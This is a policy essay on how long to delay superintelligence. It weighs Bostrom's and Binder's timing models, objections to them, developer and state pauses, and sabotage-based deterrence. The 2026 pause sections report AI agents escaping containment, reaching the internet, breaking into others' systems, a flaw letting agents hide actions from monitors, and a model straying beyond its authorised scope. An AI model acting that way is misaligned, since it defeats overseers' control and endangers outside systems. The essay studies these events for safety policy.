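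Someone who cares only about existential risk, and thinks the yearly hazard is 0.1%, should wait about 38 years, by which time the risk would be under 1%. This assumes the same danger from superintelligence and the same pace of safety research as the previous calculation. The wait is 28 years longer only because this calculation leaves out the people who would die of age and disease in the meantime.

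Bostrom's other adjustments matter much less. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Adding a normal reluctance to gamble with one's life raises it to 8.4 years, with a launch risk of 20.6%.

The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year probably overstates the case for haste. By the paper's own count, 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the next few years and too few later on, when today's young people have grown old. If the death rate among people alive today had reached 1% by the time of the launch, the same rule would give a wait of about 17 years instead of 9.4.

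### Pausing after AGI arrives

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is just after AGI arrives. His more detailed model divides the burst and slowdown that he expects in safety research into four phases:

1. For about four months, research cuts the launch risk at a rate of 70% a year.
2. For the next year, the rate is 25%.
3. For five more years, it is 5% or 10%, depending on the scenario.
4. After that, it is 2% a year for as long as anyone keeps waiting.

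In the scenario where AGI is available today and the third phase runs at 5%, the recommendation is to launch at once if the risk is 1%. The recommended pause is 3.6 months if the risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. If research has already been going on for 20 years before AGI arrives, the pauses are shorter. For a risk that began at 50%, the pause is only 11 months.

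When people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best plan is often to get there as fast as possible and then pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his model, researchers make faster progress in the first 16 months with AGI than in the years before it, so they gain by reaching those months early.

The pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years end exactly when his first three phases end, because people in the model wait while research is fast enough and stop when it slows down. The paper's best-known conclusion, a pause of months or a few years, therefore depends heavily on his guess about how long the fast phases last. He gives sensible reasons for expecting an early burst of progress, but no evidence that it would last sixteen months rather than five years.

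The same schedule gives very different answers for someone who wants only to avoid existential catastrophe. Bostrom doesn't calculate them, but they follow from Binder's rule. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years if the yearly hazard during the pause is 2%, about 7 years if it is 0.5%, and about 78 years if it is 0.1%. At the 2% hazard, launching after 1.3 years is the best choice even though the launch would have a 26% chance of ending in catastrophe. People who agree about how fast research will go can therefore disagree by decades about how long to wait, because they disagree about how dangerous the pause is.

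### Rising death rates and safety tests

In Bostrom's model, doubling the death rate during the wait to 5% a year shortens the recommended pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the launch risk starts at 20%, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years if it starts at 80%. The pause stays at 1.3 years if it starts at 50%.

These changes are modest, given that an extra 2.5% yearly chance of dying means around 200 million more deaths a year. A yearly existential risk of 0.1% would raise the chance of dying only from 2.5% to 2.6% and would hardly affect the result. Bostrom's figures are almost no help in judging the accumulation argument, because the ordinary death rate in them is so much larger than the small yearly risks that the argument is about.

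Better medicine would justify a longer wait. If death rates fell to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI arrived, the recommended pause at a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 for people with a lower discount rate. AGI might produce such medicine without superintelligence, although Bostrom points out that clinical trials and distribution take time.

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, people don't know how dangerous a launch would be. They start with seven possible values for the risk, from 1% to 99%, and consider each equally likely. They run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. Dangerous systems fail these tests more often. The results usually distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but they don't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

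No single launch date suits every case, so people then need a rule for responding to test results. If AGI were available today, a system whose risk really started at 1% would be launched after 1.4 years on average, one that started at 50% after 4.9 years, and one that started at 99% after 8.9 years. Testing lengthens the average wait by nearly two years in one of his eight scenarios and shortens it by about two years in another.

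Tests improve safety only slightly. In the scenario with AGI available today and slow later progress, they lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and rather insensitive, so better ones might reduce the risk further.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* is the angriest reply, though he counts Bostrom among the main influences on his own views on AI. He objects that Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to make people care about future generations, has now written a paper that gives them no weight. Bostrom says openly that he has limited the question this way. Haggstrom replies that a writer is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if the rest of the analysis may come too late to matter.

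He also thinks the paper misjudges what living people want. He expects that an ordinary person, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not accept even 1%. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

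In Bostrom's basic timing model, an immediate launch at a 95% risk is best only if safety research removes none of the risk. If research removes even a thousandth of the risk each year, the best wait is 17 years. Haggstrom overstates the result when he says that Bostrom's calculations favour an immediate launch at that risk in some cases.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper similarly objected that a sum of life-years leaves out people's preferences, such as wanting their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The commenter also thought that the comparison with a heart patient ignores the patient's own wishes, and predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed despite its disclaimers.

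Bostrom answered that he wouldn't argue for the person-affecting view as the whole truth, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a sensible moral outlook, so he wants to find out what it implies. He accepts that caring about one's children favours a later launch, but says that caring about one's parents favours an earlier one. In his view, the patient makes the final decision and the analysis only helps inform it. He agrees that people will probably quote the paper carelessly.

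Another commenter compared the person-affecting view to being willing to kill others to avoid dying. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might well be extinct. A third person defended the view by arguing that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

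Bostrom's reply is a good defence of writing the paper, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they only partly accept. But it doesn't make the paper's dates useful to someone whose main concern is existential risk, because the basic model gives no weight to the difference between everyone dying and most people dying. In a footnote, Bostrom allows his probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Yet the first would probably leave nobody, while the second, though an atrocity, would leave about 250 million survivors who might rebuild.

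Caring even a little about future generations makes the recommended wait much longer. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. People who want only to maximise their own life expectancy should launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%. One reader of the paper suggested this kind of test, which seems reasonable because hardly anybody is completely indifferent to whether humanity continues.

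Other readers complained that the paper doesn't estimate how likely people are to get much longer lives without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off the launch for 50 years. He works out what happens if death rates fall, but his main tables assume they won't. Some readers also pointed out that a failed launch could lead to something worse than death, since a superintelligence or its owners could keep people alive and make them suffer. Accounting for this risk would favour a longer wait, unless the wait itself carried a similar risk.

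### Which inputs decide the answer

Binder's model is better suited to existential risk, but its results are only as reliable as its four inputs. The table starts from a middle case in which a launch today carries a 50% risk, research reduces that risk at a rate of 10% a year, the yearly hazard is 0.5%, and a good launch ends the hazard completely. The best wait is then 24 years. Each row changes only one input.

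| Input | Values | Best wait | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of launching today | 10% to 90% | 7 to 29 years | Serious researchers have defended figures at both ends |
| Yearly hazard | 2% to 0.1% | 11 to 39 years | Nobody has yet observed a long period with AGI |
| Rate at which research reduces the launch risk | 50% to 1% | 8 to 41 years | Experiments cover known faults in fairly weak models |
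| Share of the hazard that a launch removes | All, a fifth, none | 24 years, 39 years, no limit | Depends on who controls the superintelligence and what it values |

Changing several numbers at once greatly widens the range of recommended waits. With a launch risk of 10% and a yearly hazard of 2%, the recommended wait is zero. With a launch risk of 90%, a yearly hazard of 0.1% and research at 1% a year, it is 229 years. Nobody can rule out either set of numbers on present evidence, although the second would require people to stay in control of AGI for more than two centuries.

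The starting risk probably gets more attention than it deserves. It affects how long people take to make a launch safe enough, but not how safe the launch should be. The rate of research affects both, and it is also the easiest of the four to estimate, because developers can measure how much each month of work improves the next model. Those measurements would be far from perfect, but there is no comparable way to measure the yearly hazard.

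That rate and the yearly hazard both depend on whether people limit AI's capabilities while they wait. The model could justify a wait of decades if the limits are firm. Otherwise, the launch risk may rise each year, in which case the model gives no reason to wait.

All these calculations also assume someone can choose the launch date and make everyone else keep to it. Bostrom doesn't believe anyone has that much control, and he lists more than a dozen ways an attempt to pause could backfire.

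## Can a longer period of control be brought about safely?

One AI developer could pause alone, the leading developers could agree to slow down together, or governments could make and enforce an agreement. Bigger agreements can last longer, but they need more policing, which can create dangers that the timing models leave out.

| | Who could break it | How others would notice | How long it could last |
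|---|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses | The developer, at any time; its rivals have promised nothing | Mostly from what the company and its staff disclose | Until a rival catches up, probably within months |
| Leading developers agree | Any of them, or a company outside the agreement | Evaluators working inside each company, and records of computing power | Until the best outsider catches up, perhaps in under a year |
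| States agree | A government with a secret project, or a state that never joined | Inspectors, satellite pictures, and records of chips and electricity | Years or decades, if the inspections work |

### How long one developer can wait

A company that is ahead of its rivals could use its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends on its own once a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is clear enough by then, the competitor may agree to stop as well. But the lead may be short. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months.

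Open-weight models limit how long the wait could last. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough chips can run or modify it, and nobody can recall it. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about 8 points on its capability index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that pattern continued, a company that stopped at AGI could expect an open-weight model of similar capability to be released about four months later.

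Open-weight models are further behind in some skills, including cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a gap of six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. A pause by the leader might also slow its followers, if they learn partly by copying its models. But the nearest closed rival is probably much closer to the leader than the best open-weight model is, so it could catch up and end the pause first.

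A four-month pause could still be worthwhile. Under Bostrom's guesses about how fast safety research goes just after AGI arrives, it would cut the launch risk from 50% to about 35%. The 1.3-year pause he recommends in that case would cut it to 26%. A lone developer could therefore get more than half of the longer pause's benefit if it still had its lead when AGI arrived, but none if it had already used up that lead on an earlier model.

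### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, first for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. But growth in OpenAI's other work offset most of the slowdown, and in September another model escaped.

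The September escape led to a second pause, which covered OpenAI's most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before training resumed on 1 October, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found software flaws that nobody had known about, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across the barriers between them. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use, so people outside the company benefited too.

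Eleven days was evidently long enough for useful security work. But the repairs make it harder for an agent to escape without making it less inclined to try, and they may be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness in a review earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

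Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the release protected the public from that model, but it does less to lengthen the interval before superintelligence, because a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research.

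Anthropic's pause was partial. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Any slowdown in the company as a whole was small. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before during the same period.

Six months earlier, Anthropic had made longer pauses less likely. Semafor reported in February that a new version of the company's safety policy dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This makes some sense for one company, since pausing may leave everyone worse off if it lets a careless rival take the lead. But if every developer followed the same rule, nobody would pause in a close race, when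 the temptation to skimp on safety is greatest.

The two companies paused during a close race that summer, but only for days or weeks, and only after their own agents had broken into other people's systems. As far as outsiders know, no leading company has stopped for several months to study a model that seemed to be working well, as Bostrom's pause after AGI would require.

### Agreements among developers

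In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise limits how fast the companies build models. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

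Companies would find it harder to agree on a pace of development than on evaluators, because they would have to define that pace. If they capped the computing power used in any single training run, an evaluator could check the cap against each company's records. But a company could keep to the cap and still improve its models through better algorithms, or describe capabilities research as safety research. An evaluator who worked in the building would be more likely to notice this than someone who only read the published reports. Competition law might also be an obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

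Even a perfect agreement among the leading companies might not last much longer than a pause by one company. The companies would not have to worry about losing a lead of a few weeks to each other, but on Epoch AI's figures the best open-weight model would still catch up in about four months. To last a year or more, the agreement would have to include the open-weight developers, including the Chinese company Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October.

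The closest thing to an industry agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check whether the monitoring works, and to be checked by an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. None of these commitments limits how quickly a company may train its next model.

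The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same date. A company could meet all of these deadlines and still have a dangerous model, because the deadlines are for setting up oversight. But an auditor who already knew a company's systems could start checking whether it was complying with a slowdown much sooner than one hired after the slowdown began.

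### Agreements between states

Governments can bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. Greenblatt thinks that strong international cooperation could give safety researchers ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares want much longer. Bostrom summarises their book as proposing a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. They seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity prepare for it.

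A government could sign such a treaty and still run a secret project. The project would be difficult to hide at present, because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips from a few suppliers and as much electricity as a town, but hiding one may become easier. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a hidden project. A project that needs three years has a 34% chance of finishing before anyone finds it. If better algorithms cut the work to one year, the chance rises to 70%. A long treaty therefore has good reason to cover research as well as chips, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find out what researchers are working on.

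Bostrom describes a more modest deal. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced just before AI became dangerous, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could verify that the biggest AI centres were idle. The two governments would need to trust the inspectors for a few months, but they would not need to define safe AI or keep the treaty in force for generations.

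Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which gives some reason to think it might be interested in a longer period of control. In the United States, by contrast, a congressional commission recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, an American sprint could prompt China to start racing too.

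So far, the two governments have agreed to talk. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after a summit in September they promised a channel for handling AI incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November. Trump ruled out a slowdown at the same time, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year. Epoch AI's four-month figure suggests a smaller lead, at least over published models. The cybersecurity gap, however, would be about a year if public benchmarks understate it by half. A long lead is still a strange reason to refuse a pause, since the country furthest ahead can pause with the least risk of being overtaken.

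Even the incident channel needs much work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. The break-in at the Australian health database shows why the reporting matters, since a government can't warn another about an incident its own companies haven't noticed or disclosed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

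The US and China made a little more progress in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue had been established. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

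If both sides keep that promise, it would reduce one of the dangers of the interval, which is that leaders in a crisis might let machines decide whether to fire. It does not slow the approach of superintelligence. Relations between the two countries also remain poor overall. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the two leaders met, and analysts in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits in a year.

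### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also hold each other back without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and bomb the data centres if that failed. A state that expected this would have little to gain from trying. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says the great powers are already close to it.

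David Abecassis of MIRI replied in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the scheme does not yet meet the conditions for deterrence, partly because it isn't clear which activities would provoke an attack. The nuclear comparison is weak here because a nuclear strike is unmistakable, while the training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like the one before it. A government might attack on a false alarm, or wait for proof until it was too late. States that feared sabotage would also have a reason to bury or scatter their data centres, which would make it harder for rivals to see what they were doing.

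This kind of enforcement itself adds to the yearly hazard of existential catastrophe. Suppose states attacked each other's data centres once every ten years on average, and one attack in fifty led to such a catastrophe. The yearly hazard would rise by 0.2 percentage points. In the middle case of Binder's model, a rise from 0.5% to 0.7% would shorten the best wait from about 24 years to 20. If one attack in five led to catastrophe, the hazard would rise by 2 percentage points, and a long wait would be hard to defend.

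Supporters can answer that a state expecting a rival to gain permanent control of the world may attack anyway, even without a formal doctrine. If so, it is better for both sides to know in advance what would provoke an attack, and to keep data centres away from cities. This argument supports clear warnings and agreed limits, but it gives little reason to rely on sabotage to keep the peace for decades.

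### How a delay can backfire

In a section called "Theory of second best", Bostrom warns that trying to reach the ideal launch date could lead to a worse one or do other damage along the way. Of the 14 dangers he lists, secret or military projects, authoritarian enforcement and a sudden jump after the pause probably matter most for existential risk.

If a pause exempts national security, AI work may move from companies to the armed forces. Bostrom expects this to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a greater risk of coups, and perhaps less competent safety research. Without an exemption, the work may continue in secret or move to countries that refused to join. But an agreement can cover governments' own projects too, and Bostrom accepts that an international ban with effective inspections might avoid some of the military dangers. Secret projects would also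 move more slowly than today's companies, because they couldn't raise money from customers, recruit openly or order hundreds of thousands of chips. Neither point applies to a national moratorium with a military exemption, which would hide the most dangerous work from the public without stopping it.

Enforcement could also give governments too much power. Bostrom fears that a strong apparatus for policing AI would move the world in a totalitarian direction, especially if it were global. The risk depends on what an agreement forbids. Inspectors would have to watch a limited number of data centres and chip factories to enforce a cap on very large training runs, and nuclear inspectors have done comparable work for decades without gaining political power. A ban on research into algorithms would be more intrusive, because governments would have to watch what people write and discuss. Yudkowsky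 and Soares also suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, a rule that would affect many universities and ordinary businesses.

The fear of authoritarian enforcement is therefore a much stronger objection to a strict, permanent ban than to a temporary cap on the largest projects. But a cap becomes less useful as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system. The longer a pause lasts, the more its enforcers will want the powers a strict ban would require.

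Progress might also be more abrupt after a pause, because unused chips and better algorithms would accumulate during it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that available computing power grows 2.5-fold each year. If that growth continued through a two-year pause, and better algorithms made each chip three times as productive each year, developers could then train a model with 56 times as much effective computing power as before. People would have had no chance to get used to systems of intermediate capability, and safety methods tested on the old models might not work on the new one.

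An agreement could prevent this by making the restart gradual. If developers could at most double the effective computing power of their largest training run every six months, they would take nearly three years to use up that 56-fold increase. The agreement could also limit chip production, and companies might buy fewer chips anyway if they couldn't train bigger models. A gradual restart looks more practical, because people would still want chips to run existing AI. But it would need inspectors for three years after the pause officially ended, when the pressure to let everyone go ahead would be greatest.

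A pause could also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. Governments could keep delaying the launch of superintelligence in the same way, even if each acted sensibly. Most people in charge are neither very old nor very ill, so they would have a personal interest in waiting a few more decades, and so would their successors. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a single dominant power or a world body might wait indefinitely. Such a long wait would be dangerous if the yearly hazard stayed high.

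An expiry date, with a fresh decision needed for each extension, is the obvious remedy, but it could end a pause while the newest model was still failing its safety tests. It might be better for the pause to lapse after a year unless independent evaluators reported a serious unfixed fault, with a limit on the number of renewals. Bostrom warns that safety standards are hard to write precisely enough for such a rule. The evaluators would also face heavy pressure from supporters and opponents of the pause.

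Pausing too early could also use up people's willingness to pause. If a pause comes long before AI is dangerous, nothing much happens, the public decides the pause was pointless, and another becomes harder to get when it would help. Calls for a pause can have a similar effect if nobody listens and no disaster follows, though Bostrom notes that they may also do some good by raising money for safety research. The risk of pausing too early favours saving a long pause until AGI is close or has just arrived, and using the time before then to prepare.

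Much of that preparation would be useful even if nobody paused. Inspectors could practise telling an idle data centre from a busy one, companies could agree on what counts as a large training run, and governments could require prompt reports of serious incidents. The United States and China might be able to do some of this through their new dialogue. If they wait until one of them is about to build superintelligence, each will have to decide within weeks whether to believe the other, with little reason to do so.
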